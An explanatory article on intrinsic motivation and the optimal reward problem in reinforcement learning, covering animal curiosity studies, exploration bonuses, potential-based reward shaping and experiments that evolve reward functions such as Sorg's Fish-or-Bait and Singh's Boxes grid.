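# Evolved intrinsic rewards and the optimal reward problem

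## Reward, fitness and curiosity in learning agents

Intrinsic rewards are rewards for activities such as exploring, playing and handling objects, which only distantly benefit an animal's survival or serve a robot designer's purpose. Psychologists first described them in animals, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have written versions of them into learning programs. The optimal reward problem, which Satinder Singh and other researchers posed in 2009, is to find the reward signal that would make a particular limited learner do best by a standard the learner does not itself pursue. Some of the reward signals found this way closely resemble curiosity.

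The older animal findings puzzled the psychologists who made them. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, recounts how Harry Harlow and two co-workers gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle in 1950. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food or water for doing so. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 *Science* article, writes that a hungry rat may spend some time on a novelty before it settles down to eat. Rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach a place they have not seen. Exploring is useful because an animal that knows its surroundings finds food sooner and escapes faster, but this did not explain why an animal would explore while still hungry or endure pain to do so.

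### The parts of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can improve by trial and error when its only feedback is a score. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. If the agent is a simulated rat in a maze, for example, the state is its position, the actions are moves to neighbouring squares, and the reward is 1 when it reaches the food and 0 at every other step.

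The agent's objective is a large *return*, the sum of its future rewards. Researchers usually *discount* later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, food the rat reaches on its next step adds 1 to the return, and food it reaches on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A short route therefore gives a higher return than a long route to the same food.

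Most of the rat's steps bring no reward, so it needs a way to tell good steps from bad ones before the food appears. A *value function* provides this by assigning each state the return the agent can expect from there. A step into a state of higher value then counts as a success immediately. In Barto's example of backgammon, an early move may prepare an advance that comes much later. A program with a good value function credits that move when the player makes it.

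Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns values for pairs of states and actions. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The expression in parentheses is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected, and α (alpha) sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. When the rat first finds the food, only the estimate for its last move rises. On a later run, the estimate for the move before that rises, and the increases gradually spread back towards the start of the maze.

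In a small, unchanging maze, these estimates converge to the true values if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent *exploits* when it takes the action with the highest current estimate, and *explores* when it takes a different one in case the estimates are wrong. Exploring can mean giving up reward, but a rat that only exploits may keep forever to the first route it finds. A common remedy is to move at random every so often, say one step in ten, but a random move is as likely to repeat something the rat did a moment ago as to try something it has neglected for a thousand steps.

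Reinforcement learning theory treats the reward as given. Barto observes that almost any bounded function from states to numbers can serve as the reward. This has let engineers apply the same methods to very different problems, but the theory does not explain where an animal's rewards come from.

### Where an animal's reward signals arise

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward from its environment, where a component called the critic scores its behaviour. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez divided this environment in two. The *external environment* is the world beyond the animal's body. The *internal environment* is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward, and it includes memories, the systems that monitor blood sugar, and the critic. Because the critic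 is inside the animal, the framework is not limited to external rewards such as food, as readers may conclude if they take the agent to be the whole animal.

On this view, food is an object in the world, and the animal's nervous system produces a reward signal in response to it. The signal's strength depends partly on how hungry the animal is. A pat on the head works the same way, and a memory can trigger a reward signal without any outside event. Because the critic is inside the animal's head in all these cases, Barto and colleagues remark that all reward is intrinsic in their model.

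The distinction between inside and outside therefore cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and neither can the source of the relevant information. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the intrinsic motivation of Harlow's monkeys depended on a real puzzle in front of them, while the extrinsic pull of food depends on an internal state of satiety. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use a child's homework to show that internal motivation can be extrinsic. If the child works to avoid punishment by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he works because he thinks it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. His motivation is intrinsic if he works simply because he enjoys the mathematics.

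Singh and colleagues distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward by how directly the rewarded behaviour affects *fitness*, an external score for a whole lifetime of behaviour, set by evolution or an experimenter standing in for it. Reward for eating is extrinsic because eating affects fitness directly in every environment, while reward for play is intrinsic because play affects fitness through a long and uncertain chain of causes. The two kinds of reward have no sharp boundary. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer Berlyne's criterion, that intrinsic motivation depends mainly on *collative* properties such as novelty, surprise and incongruity. An animal detects these by comparing pieces of information, for instance what it sees with what it expected. Gruaz and colleagues cite several recent examples, including human babies who choose a toy car that has seemingly passed through a solid wall over a normal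 toy. The two criteria usually agree, but they differ on running in an activity wheel. Animals will learn a task for the chance to do it, though it is remote from fitness and involves no obvious comparison of information. Distance from fitness is the more useful measure for a question about evolution.

### Hull's drives and the attempt to explain exploration

Clark Hull's theory, the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s, had little room for any of this. It rested on a distinction between primary and secondary reward that reinforcement learning has kept. *Primary reward* is innate, such as food to a hungry animal. *Secondary reward* comes from things that become rewarding during the animal's life because they have come to predict primary reward. For example, a click that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in itself. In a learning program, the value function plays the role of secondary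 reward.

Hull traced all behaviour to a few primary drives, including hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, a bodily deficit creates a drive that rouses the animal to act, and any act that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. Stimuli that accompany the reduction become secondary rewards. Hull modelled the theory on how the body regulates its temperature and chemistry, where a departure from the normal range triggers a response that corrects it.

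A monkey working on a puzzle isn't relieving a bodily deficit. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, described two ways psychologists had accounted for such behavior. Some proposed additional drives, as Harlow did with his manipulation drive. Others held that exploring motivates animals because of its past association with hunger, pain and other primary drives.

Robert White objected in an influential 1959 paper that adding drives to the list kept the word "drive" but abandoned most of what Hull had meant by it. An exploring animal has no deficit in its tissues, and no final act ends its urge to explore as a meal ends hunger. It also seeks out novelty, so the reward seems to come when the supposed drive rises. If a falling drive to explore is boredom, then strict drive reduction would make boredom the reward for exploring.

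The claim that exploration is a secondary reward was more interesting, because experiments could count against it.

### Why exploration does not look like a learned reward

Very young animals show a good deal of interest in exploring. This would be surprising if exploring pleased them only because it had so often led to food, since that association would take time to form. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes infant rhesus monkeys that begin to handle objects within the first few days of life, and that by two or three months learn simple problems with only the chance to handle something as their reward. Berlyne cites work showing that human newborns look longer at a checkerboard of two squares by two than at finer ones, and that by twenty weeks infants prefer one of 24 by 24. An infant monkey has drunk milk in its first days, so it could have learned some associations,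 but it would have to learn this one very fast, and handling objects brings it no milk.

When a click stops predicting food, it gradually loses its power to reward, a process called *extinction*, and only fresh pairings with food restore it. Exploration seems to stay rewarding without such pairings. Monkeys will hold open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch something lively outside, and they keep handling devices throughout a ten-hour session. When pressing a lever let monkeys hear the sounds of their colony, they pressed as often at the end of a long series of weekly tests as at the beginning.

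Singh and colleagues state the second finding, that the opportunity to explore keeps its effect without re-pairing, but they cite no particular experiment for it, and interest in any one thing plainly does fade. Berlyne reports that a rat in a new enclosure moves about less as the place grows familiar. It explores more again after some time away, though the revival is weaker on each return over several days. This is satiation with a particular place, and a new object in the cage makes the rat investigate again immediately. Extinction would be a loss of interest in new things generally, and the long experiments with monkeys are evidence against that. They do not quite exclude it, because laboratory animals eat every day and a follower of Hull could always suspect that exploring had been accidentally paired with food. Hebb thought the drive theory had serious problems but admitted that he could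 not decisively refute it. Still, early onset and persistence together make a learned origin hard to defend, and Berlyne thought it less and less likely as the results accumulated.

The effect of hunger on exploring is less clear. *Stimulation Drives* counts roughly twenty studies of rats deprived of food or water and calls their results markedly inconsistent, largely because experimenters confused exploring with running about. The better-controlled studies suggest that deprived animals explore more. That would make sense if exploring helps them find food, and it is compatible with a built-in reward for exploring, since evolution could have made the reward grow with hunger.

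Evolution may also have built in something cruder than a desire to know. Mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will repeatedly press a lever for a moment of light, though they can learn very little from it. *Stimulation Drives* therefore describes this as a drive for stimulation and change. Whether curiosity aims at information itself is a separate dispute, and neuroscientists have since used brain recordings to investigate it.

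### Exploration bonuses

To give a program a built-in taste for exploring, a designer need only add a term to its reward. An *exploration bonus* is a reward for novelty, for surprise or for doing something the agent has not tried recently, on top of whatever else earns it reward. Barto counts the bonus that Richard Sutton proposed in 1991 as a form of intrinsic reward. In the version that became standard, the agent learns a model of its surroundings, rehearses moves in that model, and treats each rehearsed move as if it brought a reward of

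r + κ√τ

where r is the ordinary reward, τ (tau) is the number of steps since the agent last made that move in that state, and κ (kappa) is a small constant. With κ at 0.01, a move that the simulated rat has neglected for 100 steps carries a bonus of 0.1. After 10,000 steps the bonus reaches 1 and is worth as much as the food.

The rest of the learning procedure stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991 that the mechanism that learns to reach ordinary goals can also serve artificial curiosity. Because that mechanism passes value backwards from state to state, the bonus affects choices made far from where it is earned. The rat will walk down familiar corridors to get to one it has neglected, which random moves would seldom achieve.

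Real rats do something similar. In early experiments with complex mazes that held no food or water, a rat at a junction usually entered the section it had visited least recently. However, rats in a T-shaped maze will repeat the same turn if it takes them to a different place, so for a rat the clock would have to measure the time since it last visited a place, rather than since it last made a movement. Sutton's bonus also returns at full strength after every long absence, whereas Berlyne's rats explored less each time they returned. A bonus that shrinks with the total number of visits would fit their behavior better.

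Exploring always has drawbacks. In the maze, a step towards a neglected corridor may be a step away from the food, and a rat that already knew everything about an unchanging maze would do worse with the bonus than without it. Exploring can also be dangerous. Berlyne mentions birds that risk their lives by approaching strange objects. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Barto quotes, asked "why do people have utility for anything else?" An animal that found only food rewarding, and that could learn, should come to value exploring wherever exploring led to food, much as the backgammon program comes to value a preparatory move. So the fact that exploring eventually leads to food and safety is not enough to explain why a process that selects only for fitness would build in a reward for exploring itself.

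## The optimal reward problem

An animal has to explore before it can learn from the food it finds that exploring leads to more food, and it has only one lifetime to do so. If the animal is short-sighted or slow to learn, a built-in reward for exploring may bring it more food than a reward for food alone. A two-armed bandit problem shows how.

### Two arms and ten pulls

A slot machine has two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal odds, and the only way to find out which is to pull it. An agent that knows these odds has ten pulls, but it considers only the next payment. Since arm B pays 0.5 on average, the agent pulls arm A. It learns nothing about arm B from this, so it makes the same choice every time and finishes with a total of 6.0.

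Now suppose the agent's reward includes an exploration bonus of 0.2 for its first pull of arm B. That pull looks worth 0.7, so the agent makes it. If arm B pays 1, the agent stays there and collects 10. If arm B pays 0, the agent goes back to arm A for the other nine pulls and collects 5.4. The average is 7.7. These totals exclude the bonus because fitness here is only what the machine pays.

The bonus has to go to the unfamiliar arm. If the agent also got 0.2 for its first pull of arm A, that arm would look worth 0.8 at the start. The agent would waste a pull on it before trying arm B, and its average would fall to 7.5. The size of the bonus matters less, because anything above 0.1 changes the first choice and the agent receives it only once.

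A planner that looks ahead over all ten pulls earns 7.7 with no bonus, because it can work out that trying arm B once may improve the next nine pulls. If the short-sighted agent lives for only one pull, it has no chance to use what it learns, and the bonus lowers its average earnings from 0.6 to 0.5. With two pulls, sampling arm B is already slightly better, earning 1.3 on average instead of 1.2. So the best reward depends on how far the agent looks ahead and how long it lives, as well as on the machine.

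### The definition

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a given learner in words, and Singh and colleagues wrote the definition as a formula the next year. In slightly simplified notation it is

r* = arg max 𝔼[ F(h) ], where r ∈ R_A, E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

A is the agent, including its learning method, its memory and all its settings. R_A is the set of reward functions under consideration, each of which the agent must be able to compute from what it has observed and done. P is a probability distribution over environments, and E is one environment drawn from it. ⟨A(r), E⟩ is agent A acting in E for one lifetime with r as its reward function. This lifetime produces a history h, the full record of the agent's observations and actions, and the fitness function F maps h to a single number. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the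 histories that chance may produce in each. "arg max" selects the r in R_A with the highest average fitness, which is the optimal reward function, r*.

In the gambling problem, P is the coin toss that determines what arm B pays, and F is the machine's total payment. Over ten pulls, F averages 7.7 under the reward with the bonus and 6.0 under the reward without it, so if R_A contains only these two rewards, r* is the one with the bonus. Over one pull, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so r* is the one without the bonus.

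The agent learns from r, not F, during its lifetime, while the search for r* compares whole lifetimes. Singh and colleagues expected the two processes to pick up different facts. A reward function has to work in every environment, so it can reflect only what those environments and the agent's own make-up have in common, such as the need to eat. The agent has to learn where the food is in its particular environment.

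The set R_A must also contain the *fitness-based reward*, which sums to the agent's fitness over its lifetime. If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward can be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Fitness can be translated into reward in other ways, and the choice can affect learning. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) points out that adding a constant c to every reward shifts the agent's discounted returns by c/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, deducting just 0.01 per step lowers all returns by 1. An agent whose estimates start at zero will then find most actions worse than it estimated and move on to actions it has not tried. A fair test therefore compares the optimal reward with the best of these translations.

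### The designer's version

Sorg restates the problem for someone who builds an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function does two jobs: the designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. Sorg separates them. The *objective reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *internal reward* guides the agent. The designer's problem is

R* = arg max 𝔼[ U(h) ], where R ∈ ℛ and h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩

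Here G is the agent, M is its environment, ℛ is the set of internal rewards the designer considers, and U(h) is the total objective reward in the history h, which the designer may discount or average. The problem has the same structure as the evolutionary one. A single environment M can represent the distribution P if it begins by randomly choosing which world the agent enters.

Suppose the designer of a chess program cares only about winning. A reward for wins alone comes so rarely that the program may learn little from it. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives the program more to learn from. The optimal reward problem is to find out whether such an addition helps this particular program win more, and how large the extra reward should be.

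Two related problems also concern the choice of a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that observed behaviour serves. Preference elicitation finds out what a designer wants, including wishes the designer has not thought to state, such as that a self-driving car should keep off the hard shoulder. Sorg takes the designer's wishes as known and asks which internal reward best serves them.

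### The guarantee and its limits

The optimal reward function never gives lower expected fitness than the fitness-based reward, because it is defined as the reward function in R_A with the highest expected fitness, and R_A includes the fitness-based reward. The designer has the same guarantee if the objective reward is in ℛ. Sorg notes that this guarantee holds even when the agent discounts later rewards and the designer does not.

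The guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as the fitness-based one is very weak. An agent's best learning rate likewise cannot do worse than the usual one, if the usual one is among those the designer tries. The guarantee also doesn't help anyone find the optimal reward. Singh and colleagues call finding the true optimum "usually intractable", and in their experiments they used the best reward found by a rough search. Such a search estimates fitness from a limited number of simulated lives, so it can select a reward that was merely lucky and does worse than the fitness-based one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reply that none of their arguments needs a true optimum, only rewards that do better than others. That is reasonable, but the guarantee covers only the optimum, so the evidence that other rewards do better has to come from experiments.

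The gain may also be zero, as it is for the planner at the slot machine. Even when the average gain is large, individual agents can lose. Half of the short-sighted agents with the bonus find that arm B is worthless and end with 5.4, less than the 6.0 they would have had without the bonus. The average also covers only environments drawn from P. If these agents moved to a casino where arm B never paid, and still believed the odds were equal, they would all end with 5.4.

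### When the best reward contradicts the objective

Sorg tested how far an optimal reward can depart from the designer's objective in a simulated world he calls Fish-or-Bait. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and an endless supply of fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer, and eating a fish is worth 1. The agent can catch a fish only if it is carrying a worm, and it may eat the worm on the way. It uses Q-learning and moves at random one step in ten. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best internal reward for each lifetime.

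The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In shorter lives, the best reward assigned a small positive value to worms and zero to fish. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, and the best reward assigned a large positive value to worms and a negative value to fish. This reversed the preferences of the designer, who values a fish at 25 worms. From 26,000 steps, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

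To make the comparison fair, Sorg also chose the best constant to add to the objective reward at each length of life. With that reward, the agent took up fishing only once lives reached about 40,000 steps. In longer lives, the optimal reward kept a lead equivalent to about 450 fish. The switch also depended on the agent. When Sorg made it move at random more often, it was more likely to eat the worm before reaching the fish, so fishing became worth rewarding only in longer lives.

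### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to help an agent learn is an older practice called *reward shaping*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, since careless ones can change it. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title about their paper, quotes an experiment in which the experimenters rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

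The remedy is to make the agent pay back what it gained whenever it loses ground. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for every step from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises towards the goal, the bicycle gains reward as it approaches and loses it as it retreats, so riding in a circle brings no net reward. The theorem is that, for any potential, the added reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

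The proof takes two lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s in the original task, which is the value that Q-learning's estimates approach. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = 𝔼[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = 𝔼[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the same equation for the task with the added reward, so the true values in that task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the action that was best before is still best.

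*Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a proof that any addition to the reward that isn't potential-based can make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns, and a good potential approximates the true value of each state. In one of the paper's grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds about four times in five. The agent learned much faster there when the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

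*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) showed that a Q-learning agent can get the same benefit without any added reward. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward, while a second receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. If both have the same experiences, each step changes their estimates by the same amount, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's correction through its reward and the second's through its estimates. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so does not affect the ranking of actions. If both take the highest-ranked action but occasionally move at random, they behave identically.

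Initial estimates matter less as an agent learns, so Singh and colleagues conclude that shaping rewards are a poor model of intrinsic rewards, which in animals last as long as the reward for food. The equivalence also means that a potential can help or hurt depending on the agent's initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the true values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which makes the shaped value of every optimal action exactly zero. If the agent's estimates also start at zero, an optimal action it has tried looks no better than actions it has not tried. Starting the estimates slightly below zero avoids this problem.

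### What shaping can and cannot repair

A guarantee about the optimal policy is of little use to an agent that will never reach that policy. Whether shaping can still help such an agent depends on what limits the agent.

Shaping can help the short-sighted gambler. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 0 until the agent tries arm B, 0.2 after that, and 0 again at the end of life. The agent then gains a bonus of 0.2 on its first pull of arm B and loses it on the last pull of its life, whichever arm it chooses. Over ten pulls, the agent samples arm B and averages 7.7. In a life of one pull, the potential starts and ends at 0, so there is no bonus and the agent correctly stays with arm A. This version of the bonus therefore avoids the loss of 0.1, provided the agent can tell which pull is its last.

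Sorg proved a general result of this kind for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Over a plan of H steps from state s₀ to state s_H, the shaping rewards cancel except at the two ends, and their discounted sum is

γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same s₀, so the potential affects the choice of plan only through the state in which a plan stops. It serves as an estimate of the reward beyond the planner's horizon. If that estimate equals the true optimal value, a planner limited only by its short horizon will choose as well as one that looks ahead to the end.

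Other faults occur inside the plan, and a potential cannot correct them because it adds the same amount to any two plans that end in the same state, whatever their routes. An ordinary reward can favour one route over the other, and Sorg proved that such rewards can express preferences that no potential can. This helps an agent whose planning goes wrong along the way, for instance because it samples only a few of the possible outcomes of each move.

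Singh and colleagues describe an agent that potential-based shaping does not help at all. A simulated bird hunts for worms that it cannot see from a distance. It plans thoroughly, but its model wrongly predicts food in places where it has eaten before, so it gets stuck. The bird is already following the optimal policy *for its model*. Adding a shaping potential would leave that policy optimal, so the bird would stay stuck. To get the bird moving, a reward has to change which policy is optimal.

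### Rewarding what to achieve or how to achieve it

In their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advised designers to use reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". An exploration bonus seems to clearly violate this advice, because the gambler's designer wants money and the bonus for arm B is a hint about how to get it.

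Barto also helped answer this objection, in a 2010 paper with Singh and colleagues. They accept the advice as a caution to designers who write hints into a reward by hand, since agents have often learned to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal. However, their experiments found rewards that contained prior knowledge and greatly increased fitness. They attribute this to extensive search, and suggest that evolution has carried out a similar search for animals.

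The reply is convincing, but only for failures that occur in the environments the search tries. A designer who guesses at a reward may not notice until too late that the bicycle is circling, whereas a search that scores each reward by how often the bicycle arrives would reject that reward immediately. The search also needs an objective to score rewards by, and Sutton and Barto's advice still applies to that objective. If a designer scores chess programs by the queens they capture, the search will find a reward that makes them good at capturing queens.

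## Evolutionary search that produces rewards for play and exploration

One way to search for a good reward is to let simulated animals inherit their rewards and see whose descendants survive. This needs no explicit fitness function, because animals that find the wrong things rewarding learn bad habits and tend to die before they reproduce. Later generations therefore mostly descend from animals whose rewards led them to learn useful behavior.

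### An artificial world with inherited evaluations

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built a simulated world to test whether learning could work with natural selection as its only feedback. The animals lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls they could bump into, and carnivores that hunted them.

Each animal had two small neural networks, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe and rebuild. The *action network* took in what the animal could see and chose a movement. The *evaluation network* took in the same information and produced one number for how good the situation was. The animal inherited the starting weights of both networks. It changed its action weights as it learned, but its evaluation weights stayed the same all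 its life. The learning signal at each step t was the change in the evaluation,

rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

where E is the output of the evaluation network and xₜ is what the animal observes at that step. Suppose an animal inherits weights that make its evaluation rise near plants. A step towards a plant then gives a positive signal, and the animal becomes more likely to make that movement when it sees something similar. An animal that inherits a high evaluation of carnivores learns to approach them in exactly the same way, and probably leaves few offspring.

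The evaluation network works much like a value function, so Singh and colleagues describe Ackley and Littman as having evolved secondary reward directly. These animals could be born with the judgment that being near food is good, which a Q-learner has to learn from experience. They then had only to learn which movements would get them there.

Populations that both learned and evolved did better than populations that did only one, and survived to the end of the simulation more often. Some individuals lived a very long time. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* reports lifetimes of 25,000 steps. Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far past the original limit, to more than three million steps.

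The very long run showed two further effects. The first was what biologists call the *Baldwin effect*. Animals at first had to learn to approach plants, and selection gradually built this tendency into the starting weights of their action networks. The second was *shielding*, in which good innate behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. For example, an animal that flees carnivores from birth may have an evaluation network that rates carnivores highly. This does little harm because the animal is seldom near a carnivore long enough to learn from it. An inherited reward can therefore help a lineage acquire a behaviour and then decay once the behaviour is innate.

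Ackley also edited the genes of some successful animals so that they would use resources they had been neglecting. According to *Out of Control*, the edited animals did better individually than any before them, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. A designer who writes a fitness function has to decide whether to measure the success of individuals or of the population.

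Offspring in the artificial world did not inherit what their parents had learned. In a separate experiment, on different problems and with about a million individuals, Ackley and Littman let offspring inherit improvements their parents had acquired during their lives, and the solutions were almost twice as good. Animals cannot pass on most of what they learn this way, but they can pass on a reward that leads each generation to learn the same useful thing again.

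### A second look at the artificial world

Ackley and Littman's results are hard to check because they reported few of their settings, omitted the learning rates, and published no code or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore wrote a new version of the experiment with open code and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. They stopped every run at 2,000 steps to limit the computation required.

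With neural networks, populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, those that only learned lasted 1,015, and those that only evolved lasted 837. Populations that only evolved did worse than animals with fixed random weights, which lasted 905 steps, and animals that moved at random, which lasted 864. As in the original version, the combination did best and learning alone beat evolution alone, but adding evolution to learning increased survival time by only about 6 per cent. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a larger gain by replacing both networks with short lists of rules. Populations that only learned then lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural populations that both learned and evolved.

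Two thousand steps is a very short time for evolution, less than a thousandth of Ackley and Littman's longest run, so the small contribution of inheritance here does not contradict their results. The larger problem for the study of rewards is that neither comparison shows how much of the benefit came from the inherited evaluations and how much from the inherited starting behaviour.

### Robots and shaping rewards

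Later researchers evolved the reward more directly. In 2007, Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre evolved the internal reinforcers of a robot that learned by reinforcement. In 2008, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and Christensen used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best candidates in a population, to find both shaping rewards and good settings for the learning algorithm. In the same year, Uchibe and Doya evolved intrinsic rewards by *embodied evolution*, in which the robots themselves carry and exchange the evolving settings. Each robot maximises its intrinsic reward, and extrinsic rewards constrain what it may learn.

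Singh and colleagues consider the work of Elfwing and his co-workers the closest to their own, but Elfwing's group used shaping rewards, which leave the optimal policy unchanged. Uchibe and Doya's learning method likewise ensures that the robot's extrinsic rewards determine its eventual policy. Neither search could have found a reward that permanently changes what the agent tries to do, like the one that led Sorg's short-lived agents to prefer worms to fish. Singh and colleagues removed this restriction and varied only the agent's reward and two learning settings.

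### The Boxes experiment

Their best-known experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four three-by-three rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the grid's four corners, which allows six arrangements, and each simulated agent spends its whole life in one of them. The agent can open a box, eat, or move in four directions, although a move sometimes fails.

A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes unless the agent eats it during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, so it stays open for about ten steps on average. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. The agent is hungry the rest of the time.

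The agent uses Q-learning, with γ at 0.99. It observes its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there is food on its square. Its reward can depend only on its hunger and the state of the boxes, and lies between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind. They tested each one with several learning rates and rates of random movement and kept the best combination, so that no reward function scored poorly just because the settings didn't suit it. They report fitness averaged over 200 sampled environments.

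The experiment had two versions. In the first, closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the second, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The empty period was an extreme imitation of childhood, when an animal can play but nothing it does yet counts towards its fitness.

In both versions the best reward led to more meals than the best fitness-based reward. The table gives the winning values.

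| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Late food: best reward | Late food: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
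| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only in the step after the agent opens it, so rewarding that state rewards opening a box. When food was available throughout, the best reward function gave 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box and a small penalty in every other state in which the agent was hungry.

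The winning reward also encouraged a better way to forage. An agent that waits beside one box until it closes, then opens it and eats, earns 0.3 per meal because the other box stays closed. An agent that runs between the boxes often earns 0.7, because the box it just left is still open when it eats from the other. Running back and forth yields more food in most of the six arrangements, because the trip between boxes takes fewer than ten steps on average. Agents with the best reward learned to do this, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box.

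In the late-food version, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 at every step of the first half, so the agent has no reason to prefer opening a box to walking into a wall. Under the best reward, opening a box is the best thing the agent can do, so it learns the way to both boxes while they are still empty. When food arrives at step 10,000, these agents start eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the fitness-based reward improve only gradually as they learn that opening boxes leads to food.

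More play did not always make a reward function better. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than they did with the winning one, but they opened boxes without stopping to eat.

### Penalties and optimistic starting values

In the late-food version, the agent's reward for opening a box is −0.01, the same as under the fitness-based reward. Opening is attractive only because the other hungry states give −0.05. Adding 0.05 to every reward would leave the agent's best policy unchanged, because its life is not divided into episodes. Opening a box would then give 0.04, an ordinary hungry step 0, and a meal 0.35 or 0.55. Despite the negative sign, the agent is in effect rewarded for each box it opens, with roughly a tenth of the reward for a meal.

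Sorg pointed out that adding a constant to the reward can still change how the agent learns. A penalty at every step makes the agent's near-zero starting estimates optimistic, so it keeps trying new actions even though it gets no reward for exploring.

The fitness-based reward also benefits from optimistic starting estimates. Singh and colleagues tested a *simple* version of it, which rewards eating and gives 0 otherwise. The best reward did much better than this version, and they suggest this is because the simple reward cannot make the starting estimates optimistic. A small constant penalty for hunger, with no reward for opening boxes, made up part of the difference.

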